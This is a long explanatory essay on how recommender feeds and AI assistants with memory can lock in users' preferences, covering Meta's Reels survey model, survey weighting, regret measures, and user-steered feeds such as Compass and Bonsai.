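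Researchers have tested parts of this story. *Memadapter* (2026) describes a 350-case benchmark that tests whether a model chooses the latest valid memory over an outdated one, and Xiao and colleagues measured how well models update their entries. These tests represent the passage of time with text, so they show whether a model can handle a change that someone has mentioned, whereas Daniel never mentioned that he had stopped running. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) names reliance on outdated information as a risk of assistants with lasting memory, which doesn't establish how often it causes harm.

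The long-term claims remain untested because none of these studies followed people for months to see whether memory narrowed what an assistant offered them, whether their tastes changed as a result, or whether they could get back to what they had liked before. The longest interval between two judgements by the same person was three days. Lock-in through memory is a reasonable worry, since models often give old preferences too much influence and people can't choose options they are never offered. But people also get bored, ask for something else and use other services, and tests of single answers can't show whether this is enough to prevent lock-in.

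A company could test whether an assistant's memory locks in users' preferences by randomly giving half of its new users memories that expire after three months unless the user renews them, and the other half memories that last. After a year, it could compare the range of suggestions each group had received and ask users in both groups what they wished they had seen more of. Switching memory off after a year would be a weaker test because, as on X, people would keep the tastes they had acquired.

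### Choice within limits

Even if an assistant used every memory correctly, it would still be unclear how far it should adapt to one person. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) discussed this question in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, soon after ChatGPT gained its memory. They point out that without personalisation, hundreds of millions of people share a single default, which typically reflects feedback from fewer than a hundred people. An assistant that adapts could serve people who write in a dialect, teach a student from where she left off, and respect values that its developers don't share. It could also make people feel that the technology is theirs.

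Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. People may come to depend on an assistant because it is useful, and tell it too much because it seems to understand them. An assistant that adapts to their views may confirm their mistakes, and feedback can narrow their tastes, as it does with recommenders. Minorities may have to do the most work correcting the assistant, because the default suits them least.

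Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control, in which no level may override the one above it. The law forbids some things, such as material depicting child abuse. Each company sets further limits within the law, for instance on how extreme an assistant's politics may become. Users decide the rest within those limits, including style, reading level and what the assistant remembers.

The argument for leaving the rest to users resembles John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do what doesn't harm others. It is strong for reading level and most tastes, where the user knows more than the company and bears the consequences. It is weaker for politics, because many people who each choose an assistant that agrees with them can together produce a more divided society. The middle level is meant to deal with such cases, but Kirk and colleagues recognise that a company's limits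 may reflect its interest in profit as well as its ethics.

These limits govern what people may have, and drum and bass at midnight breaks no law or company policy. Kirk and colleagues explicitly don't claim that users would, on reflection, endorse the results of personalisation, particularly when an assistant infers their preferences from behaviour. Being free to choose helps Daniel only if he has chosen what his assistant stores about him.

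*Personalize-then-Store* (2026) suggests that people should opt in to memory and approve each entry before the assistant stores it. Approval would catch outright mistakes, which the paper's own method for deciding what to store can't correct later. But approving entries takes effort, and Daniel would have approved "likes music with a heavy beat" in spring, because it was true then. An entry that read "likes a heavy beat for running, April" would have served him better, especially if the assistant asked whether it still applied before basing an answer on it in November.

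## Surveys as a measure of what a feed is worth to its users

An assistant can ask Daniel whether he still likes a heavy beat before relying on that entry. But a video platform guesses what he wants hundreds of times a day, so it can ask him about only a few of those guesses and has to predict his answers about the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Reels, Facebook's short videos.

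### From a few answers to every video

Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about the video the user has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) note in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a small fraction of users often produces most of a platform's likes and comments. A random survey can also reach people who watch a lot but never like or comment.

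Meta reduces each answer to yes or no and trains a small model, called UTIS (for User True Interest Survey), to predict it. The inputs include predictions the main ranking system already makes, such as the chance the user will like the video. UTIS then estimates the probability of a yes for any user and any video, including users Meta never surveyed. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, when it gathers candidate videos for each user.

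Meta doesn't say how large the boost is, but its researchers have published the rule for a similar system. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues predict the probability p that a user would say they are likely to come back for more posts like a given video. They use this prediction to adjust a ranking that still rests largely on predicted engagement. If p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount α. If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p), and in between it stays the same. With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.8 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.5 is unaffected, and one with p = 0.2 loses 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09.

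### What the 48.3% measures

Before UTIS, Meta used rules to guess people's interests from the groups of topics they had engaged with. The abstract of Meta's paper, in ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*, warns that such rules easily fall into a feedback loop with the ranking.

Meta compared the old rule and UTIS with users' survey answers:

| | What it measures | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
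| Precision | Share of the videos flagged as a match that users also called a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of the videos users called a match that the method flagged | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all videos the method judged correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Social Media Today reported that Meta's "alignment with true user interests" had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. That appears to compare the old rule's precision with the new model's accuracy; precision rose to 63.2%. All these figures measure how well a method predicts survey answers, not the share of people's feeds that matches their interests.

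The table allows a rough estimate of m, the share of rated videos that were a match. The old rule missed 54.6% of the matches, or 0.546m, and correctly flagged the other 0.454m. Since 51.7% of its flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged 0.454m × 0.517/0.483 = 0.486m. Its errors therefore totalled 1.032m. They made up 40.5% of all judgements, so m is about 39%. The figures for UTIS also give 39%.

A rule that always answered "no match" would thus have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. UTIS beats the "no match" rule by about 11 percentage points, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than a jump from 48.3% to over 70%.

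Meta also ran an A/B test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If 39% of ratings had been high before and the 5.4% is a relative increase, the new share would be about 41%. The test shares a weakness with OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update, because Meta judged the new ranking partly by the kind of rating it had trained the model to predict.

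### Why interest is not enough

If Meta asked Daniel at midnight how well a street-fight video matched his interests, he would honestly answer 5. The survey doesn't cover whether he is glad to be watching it or would rather be asleep.

Researchers often treat survey answers as more than stated preferences. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire responses as directly reflecting users' "true satisfaction", although they are stated preferences about one video that users give seconds after watching it. These responses may well be closer to true satisfaction than clicks are.

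The choice of question also matters. Bakhshi and colleagues put three questions to separate samples of roughly 59,000 to 76,000 people in 18 countries. They asked whether a video matched people's interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They then tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would use the platform the next day:

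| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| With the interest answer | 78.2% |
| With the worth-your-time answer | 78.0% |
| With the likely-to-return answer | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. Meta's claim that UTIS improved retention could still be true, because a model that changes every video in a feed could have an effect that can't be predicted from one answer about one video.

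People can return to a feed out of craving as well as because it benefits them, so the return question is not necessarily the best measure of value. It predicts return because it asks about return, and a company that selects questions by how well they predict return will tend to pick those closest to the behaviour it already tracks.

Some evidence suggests that the return question also reflects quality. When Bakhshi and colleagues used its predictions in the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. They acknowledge that next-day predictions and a two-week experiment don't establish longer-term value.

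Preference shift can affect the answers to these questions however they are worded. Meta's ratings would also improve if Daniel's interest in street fights rose from a 3 to a 5 because he had seen them in his feed for a year.

### When satisfied people answer more often

A survey also misleads if the people who answer differ from those who scroll past. Suppose an app shows a question to 1,000 people, half of them satisfied and half dissatisfied. If 10% of the satisfied people answer and 5% of the dissatisfied people do, the app receives 50 satisfied answers and 25 dissatisfied ones. The raw result is 67% satisfied, although the true share is 50%.

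*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects this by dividing each answer by the probability that the person would give one. A satisfied answer counts as 1/0.10 = 10 people and a dissatisfied one as 1/0.05 = 20:

(50 × 10) / (50 × 10 + 25 × 20) = 500 / 1,000 = 50%

The arithmetic works because the example gives the two response rates. A real platform can't observe them, because it doesn't know how many of the people who didn't answer were dissatisfied. It can only calculate response rates for groups it can identify, such as age groups, countries, or frequent and occasional users. If it can't divide the 1,000 people into such groups, every answer gets the same weight and the result stays at 67%.

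Suppose the platform can at least tell 500 regular users from 500 occasional ones. Of the regular users 400 are satisfied, and of the occasional users only 100 are. With the same response rates as before, the regular users give 45 answers, 40 of them satisfied, which is a response rate of 9%. The occasional users give 30 answers, 10 of them satisfied, a rate of 6%. The weighted result is

(40/0.09 + 10/0.06) / 1,000 = (444 + 167) / 1,000 ≈ 61%

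This is better than 67% but still well above the true 50%, because within each group satisfied people remain more likely to answer.

Meta reports that it weights Reels survey answers to correct for sampling and non-response, but doesn't describe how. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their survey answers by age, region, activity and time on the platform, and checked that the groups then matched closely on those characteristics. That check can't show whether people who ignored the question thought less of the video than those who answered.

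TikTok has tested a similar correction. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict whether a user would submit a survey. An important input was how many surveys the user had submitted before. They used the predictions to weight the survey answers used to train a second model, which they measured by *AUC*, here the probability that it ranks a video a user disliked above one a user didn't dislike. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, AUC on the satisfaction survey rose from 0.71 to 0.855. In live tests, the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%.

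The improvement among reluctant users is encouraging, but the researchers could calculate it only for those who eventually answered. People who never answer may differ from them. A platform could find out by paying a random sample of people who ignored a survey to answer it later. Yu and colleagues also point out that some users may answer at random, which weighting for non-response cannot fix.

### Anchoring on one trusted signal

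A platform could do without surveys if it had one action whose meaning it trusted. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used Twitter's "See less often" button, which users could press on notifications about tweets. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each notification and assume that nobody presses the button on a notification they value. They use the button as an *anchor* to infer what all the other actions mean.

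As a simplified example, suppose people press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications whose tweets they retweet, then they didn't value 5% of those notifications (0.5% ÷ 10%). So when someone retweets a tweet, there is a 95% probability that they valued the notification.

Clicks are harder to interpret. Suppose people press the button on 7% of the notifications they click. The same calculation gives 7/10, so 70% of clicked notifications would have no value, and clicking would look like a bad sign. But people often click to find out what a notification is about before they dismiss it. If they press the button on 20% of the unwanted notifications they click, the share with no value is 7/20, or 35%. Similarly, with the real data, the model gave a clicked notification a 32% chance of being valued without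 a link between clicking and pressing the button, and a 65% chance with the link.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user has done, the chance of pressing the button still depends on whether they value the notification.
- Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other recorded actions. It is usually the last thing a user does with a notification.
- Once someone has pressed the button, knowing whether they clicked first reveals nothing more about the value of the notification.

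Milli and colleagues also can't observe some of the figures they need, so they assume that users value half of the notifications the algorithm chose and none of those Twitter sent at random. They use the difference in behaviour between the two sets to estimate how value affects clicking, and warn that this method is rough. If the algorithm had previously been optimised for clicks, its notifications would get more clicks for reasons other than value.

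The estimated chance that a user values a notification is 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the second audit of X, in which replies had almost no relation to people's values. Replies to notifications may be friendlier than replies in the feed. But the method would also produce a high estimate for replies if people in an argument seldom ask to see less of it.

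Daniel has never pressed "See less often" on a street fight. Using that button as the anchor identifies what people reject on the spot, but it can easily miss what they enjoy now and regret later. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor helps define "value". A designer could use the same mathematics with a different anchor, such as a user saying the next day that a video had been a waste of time, to measure something closer to reflective preference. Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether the model's estimates came out in a plausible order, and they suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers as a further test.

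### What practitioners say works

Companies have run many more experiments with such signals than they have published. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Five of these platforms were already predicting answers to surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained only about 4% of the variation (0.2²). Even weak predictions can improve a feed when averaged over many videos, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one video.

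The practitioners also found that small changes in wording mattered. Asking whether a post makes you angry can get quite different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, it was hard to get anything but 4s and 5s. People called so many videos "worth your time" that the question barely separated decent videos from excellent ones, and one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

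This sensitivity gives companies some room to choose the answer they want. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can search for "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but answers to a question picked for that purpose aren't independent evidence that users share the aim.

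Platforms also use *quality signals*, scores that belong to an item and don't depend on who is viewing it, such as whether it is clickbait. The practitioners often saw quality and predicted engagement pull in opposite directions in the short run. Two experiments suggest that quality can win later:

| Experiment | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality signals for a random group | About 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Less activity overall after two years |
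| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and grown after three months |

Companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks. On this evidence, such a test would have favoured removing Facebook's quality signals and keeping YouTube's tabloid videos. The figures come from leaked documents, books and an executive's account, so they may not be typical of what platforms find. The workshop summary's evidence for surveys is weaker still. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since claimed improved retention in its account of Reels, but didn't say by how much or for how long.

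### Asking after the session is over

To find out what a feed is worth to its users, a company can also ask them after a session, or study how they fare without the feed.

A delayed regret question measures how Daniel judges his evening the next morning, much as the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment measured how a purchase turned out. But Daniel's standards can change, unlike those of a shopper with a fixed requirement, who can tell when she has bought the wrong television. If using the feed gradually leads him to think five hours' sleep is normal, he will report less regret without sleeping any better. Also asking him when he fell asleep would help to reveal this.

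Paid deactivation goes further by measuring the effect of the whole product. Researchers pay a randomly chosen group to stay off a platform for some weeks, then compare them with people who carry on using it. They can measure outcomes like mood, sleep and, as in the 2018 Facebook experiment, political polarisation. Effects on wellbeing may need large samples to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of exactly that size. Leaving a platform may well have a larger effect, but a month's absence doesn't remove tastes that took years to form. If Daniel spends the month missing the street fights in his feed, he will say it was a bad month, and his answer will count in the app's favour even though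 the app helped create the craving.

Surveys can estimate a feed's value in dollars by asking users what they would pay to keep it or what they would accept to give it up. Suppose Daniel would pay $5 a month to keep his video app but would want $40 to give it up for a month. Both answers can be sincere, because giving something up often feels worse than not buying it. The $40 may also include compensation for being the only one at work who hasn't seen last night's clips, which he wouldn't need if everyone else gave up the app too. Now suppose that a year ago he would have wanted only $10. The extra $30 could mean that the videos have improved or that he finds it harder to stop. One way to separate the two would be to offer him a lock that closes the app at eleven each night. If he would pay $3 a month for the lock, some of the $40 reflects a habit he would like to break.

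A long holdout test keeps a random group of users on an older or simpler feed for months or years, which reveals slow effects that a two-week test misses. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, the time they spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. People in Twitter's chronological holdout, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer tweets per day than other users. Holdouts usually record behaviour, so preference shift can distort their results too. Users with the ranked feed may see more tweets because it serves them better, or because it has made them want more tweets.

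Unlike the other three measures on their own, a holdout preserves a group that the newer ranking has not directly influenced. The company could show the same fifty videos to both groups, including people who had since left the platform, and ask which were worth their time. If the group with the newer ranking rated street fights much higher, that would be good evidence that the feed had changed people's tastes. The company would still have to decide whose ratings to follow, and it could begin by telling its users what it had found.

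## Feeds steered by users' stated goals

A platform could ask people in advance what they want from a feed and then use their answers to choose what to show them. People would need to have thought about their answers, and the platform would have to keep following those answers even when people behaved differently.

### What people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on news articles. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They used the answers to train two sets of models, which took a person's reactions to 42 of the articles and made predictions about the other ten. One set predicted which of the ten the person would actually most want to read, and the other predicted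 which they would ideally want to read.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 articles and each received one recommendation, chosen by one of the two sets of models or at random. Both sets beat random choice on every measure. The two sets often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom their picks differed. All rows except the first and last show answers on seven-point scales.

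| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked less on the ideal article and enjoyed it less, but felt that their time on it was better spent. A company choosing between the systems by clicks would have picked the other one.

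The click was a choice between the recommended article and one drawn at random from the ten. Of the people offered their supposed ideal, 60% chose the random article. Everyone then had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice. This keeps the later ratings comparable, and the benefits were much the same for people who had turned the article down. But a real feed can't make Daniel watch the cooking video he skipped.

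The choice of articles also favoured the ideal system. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them diverged. In the training data, moving from the "actual" recommendation to the "ideal" one would have lowered people's actual preference by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale and raised their ideal preference by 14.8 points. The trade-off may be less favourable in an ordinary feed.

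Personalisation added little to the ideal recommendations. Giving everyone the single article with the highest average ideal score would have satisfied their ideals almost as well, scoring 65.1 compared with 68.3 for personalised recommendations. The gain from personalisation was about twice as large for actual preferences. People may share many ideals, or they may share ideas about what they ought to read, which would again be social desirability bias. The ratings after reading are some evidence against the second explanation, but someone who thinks they should read about personal finance may also think that doing so was time well spent.

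### Prompts in the middle of a feed

Khambatta and colleagues learned people's ideals from a long questionnaire, which few users of a video app would fill in. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) use a browser extension to collect people's goals while they watch YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos.

A user creates a goal by typing a title, such as "cooking", and marking it *See More* or *Avoid*. A language model expands the title into a rubric of up to five bullet points describing the videos that fit the goal. YouTube loads a queue of videos ahead of time, which gives Compass a few seconds to examine each one before the user reaches it. A model writes a short description of the video from its title, tags and three still images, and Compass calculates how similar the description is to the goal.

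If the similarity is close to the cut-off, Compass asks the user whether the video fits the goal and uses the answer as an example to revise the rubric. Daniel might confirm that a video about sharpening knives counts as cooking. Compass also suggests new goals when the user likes or dislikes a video, and periodically summarises what they have been watching.

To change the feed, Compass works around YouTube's recommender without replacing it:

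- When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a *See More* goal, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and watches and likes them as if it were the user.
- If YouTube is slow to respond, it inserts matching videos into the feed directly.
- It deletes videos that match an *Avoid* goal before the user sees them.

The background tab uses a stated preference to generate fake revealed preferences. YouTube would record that Daniel had liked cooking videos he never saw. This could serve him well, but if many people used such a tool, their simulated likes would also enter the pooled feedback that YouTube uses to predict what everyone else wants.

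### What a study of 15 people can show

The researchers tested Compass over ten days, with up to five half-hour sessions per person. Eight people used the full system. Seven used a version without the prompts, in which they had to open a separate page to change a goal. That version simulated likes once when a user created a goal, and again only if the user pressed a button.

| | Compass | Version without prompts |
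|---|---|---|
| Refinements to goals, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Watched videos that matched a *See More* goal | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Watched videos that matched an *Avoid* goal | 6.5% | 19.0% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. The 0.14 represents one refinement among seven people. Compass users made 92 refinements, 73 of them in the feed, and most consisted of marking a video as a good or bad example.

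This is good evidence that people will correct a goal if asked, and that continual steering can change what YouTube shows. The size of the effect is much less certain. Barua and colleagues recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, mostly people in their late teens or early twenties, and assigned them to the two versions alternately. They call their results suggestive.

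The feeds without prompts were also catching up. Their share of wanted videos rose by about six percentage points per session, while the share for Compass stayed level. If those rates had held, the two would have met around the seventh session. Compass may mainly deliver a good feed sooner, which could still matter to someone who would otherwise give up.

A harder problem is that the researchers scored each feed against the goals a person had at the end of the session, some of which Compass had suggested. Suppose 20 of the 100 videos in a woman's feed are about cooking, which she has asked for, and another 25 are about guitars. She likes a guitar video, Compass proposes guitars as a goal, and she accepts. The share of videos that match her goals rises from 20% to 45%, although the feed has not changed.

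This probably accounts for only part of the gap. Compass users accepted 18 of their 80 goals from suggestions, and both groups created about ten goals per person. The researchers also scored both groups with the same classifier, which ignored the examples that people had added. But that classifier closely resembled the one Compass uses to steer feeds, so a video that both classifiers misjudged would have counted as a success.

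The participants' own ratings showed a more modest effect. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds (5.28 compared with 4.19). They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not significant. Khambatta and colleagues found a clear effect on a similar question with 2,504 people, and a study of 15 people could easily miss an effect that size.

### Sliders and sentences

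Compass users mostly asked for topics, such as Formula 1 or healthy recipes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* instead lets people steer their feeds by Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scores how strongly each post on X expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is the weighted sum of its value scores. If Daniel gives caring a weight of 1 and power −0.5, a post about neighbours repairing a fence (caring 5, power 0) scores 5, and a politician's boast (caring 1, power 6) scores 1 − 3 = −2.

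To test whether people could tell the feeds apart, the researchers showed 141 users pairs of unlabelled feeds drawn from their own For You posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value the user held strongly. The users identified the value feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time when they had changed one weight, but only 61.5% when they had changed several.

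So people can notice the sliders' effect, though less clearly when values compete. Neither experiment tested whether people would choose such a feed over X's for a month. Values can also be an imprecise way to express a wish. Turning down pleasure might remove the street fights from Daniel's feed, but it could also remove many of the cooking videos.

Written instructions are more precise. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton system that turns a paragraph of ordinary language into a feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers supply feeds. A language model converts the paragraph into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. The model then scores every post from 0 to 10 against these lists and removes those that score 0. Bonsai ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and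 popularity, using a weighted Borda count with weights the user chooses. Popularity counts a reply as two likes and a repost as three, so pooled engagement still has some influence unless the user gives it little weight.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Other people compared a sample of posts with the instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been excluded. Several users were delighted, and one liked no longer having to ration likes and replies for fear of how they would affect the feed. Ariela, who skips cat videos she enjoys so that Douyin will show her something else, would have the same relief.

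But the work of maintaining a feed put others off. Of the 15 participants, four put a lot of effort into their feeds and thought it worthwhile, five were satisfied with their first attempt and barely changed it, and six found that their first feed fell short and either abandoned it or built another. Some wishes were also hard to write down. One participant struggled to describe a personal sense of humour, and several wanted to point to examples instead, which Compass allows.

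The study by El Malki and colleagues had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to design a feed are probably unusually keen on control. The results show what such users can do with written instructions, but not how many others would make the effort to write them.

### When an instruction and a habit disagree

Large platforms have begun to offer similar controls. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people their inferred interests and lets them ask for more or less of each topic. Instagram also lets them reset their recommendations. In October 2026, Facebook introduced controls that accept requests in the user's own words.

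A feed that accepts users' requests usually also keeps learning from their behaviour. Suppose an app ranks videos by predicted engagement and adds 0.3 to the score of anything Daniel has asked for. Fight videos start at 0.6 and cooking videos at 0.4, so his request for cooking raises it to 0.7 and puts it first. Some fight videos still appear, and he watches them to the end, which gradually raises their predicted engagement to 0.75. They now rank above cooking again, and Daniel may conclude that the app ignored his request.

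The systems above resolve this conflict differently. Bonsai ignores clicks, so its rules change only when the user gives a new instruction. Compass lets the user's behaviour steer YouTube's recommender, but intervenes when a goal falls below 6% of the feed. This maintains a minimum of cooking in Daniel's feed, which can still contain many fights unless he also bans them.

If a user asks for cooking videos but skips every one, it isn't obvious whether the app should follow his request or his behavior. More data on his skipping won't settle this, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. The app could tell him that he has skipped the last twenty cooking videos and ask whether he still wants them.

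A reset avoids the conflict by deleting the app's estimate, but it doesn't change Daniel's tastes. In the earlier model with two topics, his interest in fights had reached 0.713 after ten weeks. If a reset gives him an even split for a while, his interest drifts down towards 0.5 without falling below it. Fights are still his favourite when personalisation resumes, and they get 80% of the slots again. If the app instead follows an instruction to give cooking 80% of the slots, his interest in fights falls to 0.47 after six weeks, and from then on the app would favour cooking even without the instruction. A reset may work much better for someone whose tastes the app had estimated wrongly, or who had already lost interest in what it showed.

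All this depends on people using the controls. Barua and colleagues cite earlier research finding that users seldom discover settings outside the feed, that motivated users gradually forget to maintain them, and that only a small fraction of people on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. In their own study, the seven people without prompts had just been shown how to adjust their feeds and were earning $80 for taking part, yet they pressed the button to realign their feeds fewer than twice each on average, and one forgot that the system existed.

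Some of this neglect is reasonable, because people can't easily tell whether a control works. Two of Bonsai's participants complained that asking X or Bluesky for less of something had no effect. Another had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics, but found X's "not interested" button effective. If most people never use the controls, the default still determines what they see, as it did for most participants in the X experiment.

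### Can a stated goal lock someone in?

A written goal can stay on record after the user has stopped wanting it, as Daniel's taste for a heavy beat stayed in his assistant's memory. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), a commentary on moving algorithms from people's "wants" towards their "shoulds", notes that algorithms can cope with changes in behaviour, but that this is harder when people's normative preferences change too. If a system treats last year's goal as what Daniel really wants, it will treat his new interests as lapses.

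Still, a goal in a list is easier to escape than a hidden estimate, because the user can read it and delete it. A *See More* goal that secures a small share of the feed leaves room for other things. An *Avoid* goal is riskier because it removes videos that might change the user's mind or show that the filter is too broad. If Daniel bans fights, he may never find out that the filter also hides judo lessons. Compass deletes confident matches without telling the user which videos they were. It was supposed to ask about doubtful matches but never did during the study, probably because the researchers had set the threshold too strictly. It would help if the app occasionally listed what it had removed and let each ban expire unless the user renewed it.

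People may also ask for an echo chamber. The timeline that Milli and colleagues rebuilt from users' stated preferences contained fewer posts by political opponents, and a feed that takes instructions could exclude them altogether. One of Bonsai's participants accepted that ordinary feeds create echo chambers too, but felt bad about writing the rules for one. That discomfort may be useful, since it makes people notice a choice they would otherwise have made unknowingly by clicking, but it won't stop someone who doesn't feel it.

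*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far users can move a value from its usual prevalence across the population, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Both would keep some disagreement in the feed, but they would also override the user's instructions to serve a goal someone else chose. Overriding them is easier to defend for posts about politics than for posts about football.

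The evidence on whether these feeds narrow what users see is limited but mildly reassuring. Compass feeds were about as varied as the others, and Bonsai users reported finding people and sources they would never have come across otherwise. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens after a year with the same instructions.

### Whose goal is it?

Compass is meant to record what people want on reflection, but its prompts can also influence the answer. Suppose Daniel dislikes a fight clip because the commentary is stupid. Compass asks a language model for a topic slightly broader than the video, and offers "street fights" as something to avoid. He taps yes, and the list now contains a goal he endorses and might well be glad of, but hadn't formed before the prompt appeared. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a similar effect, preference pollution, in which a predicted rating sways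 the rating a user then gives.

The prompts put little pressure on users, who swiped past 72.3% of them and accepted about a quarter of the suggested goals. Users became less likely to reject prompts, by 3.2 percentage points per session, but didn't confirm more of them. Barua and colleagues take the drop in rejections as a sign that the prompts were getting more accurate, but users may have stopped bothering to answer.

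A feed without prompts influences people too, so it would be unfair to compare Compass with reflection free of all influence. Compass should be judged by whether users would stand by the goals later, which an experiment could test. Compass could suggest a goal to a random half of the users who dislike a given kind of video. A week later, researchers could ask all of these users, away from the feed, to write down what they want more and less of. If the goal appeared often among those who had seen the suggestion and hardly ever among the rest, it would have come largely from the prompt. The researchers could then show both groups the same arguments for and against the goal and see who kept it.

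Prompts also influence which goals people think of. Although Compass summarised wider patterns, its users mostly wrote goals about topics, and seldom about variety, pace or compulsive use. Barua and colleagues suspect that questions asked during a video draw attention to what is on screen. Questions about videos could get Daniel more cooking videos and still leave him watching them at one in the morning, unless he was also asked when he wanted to stop.
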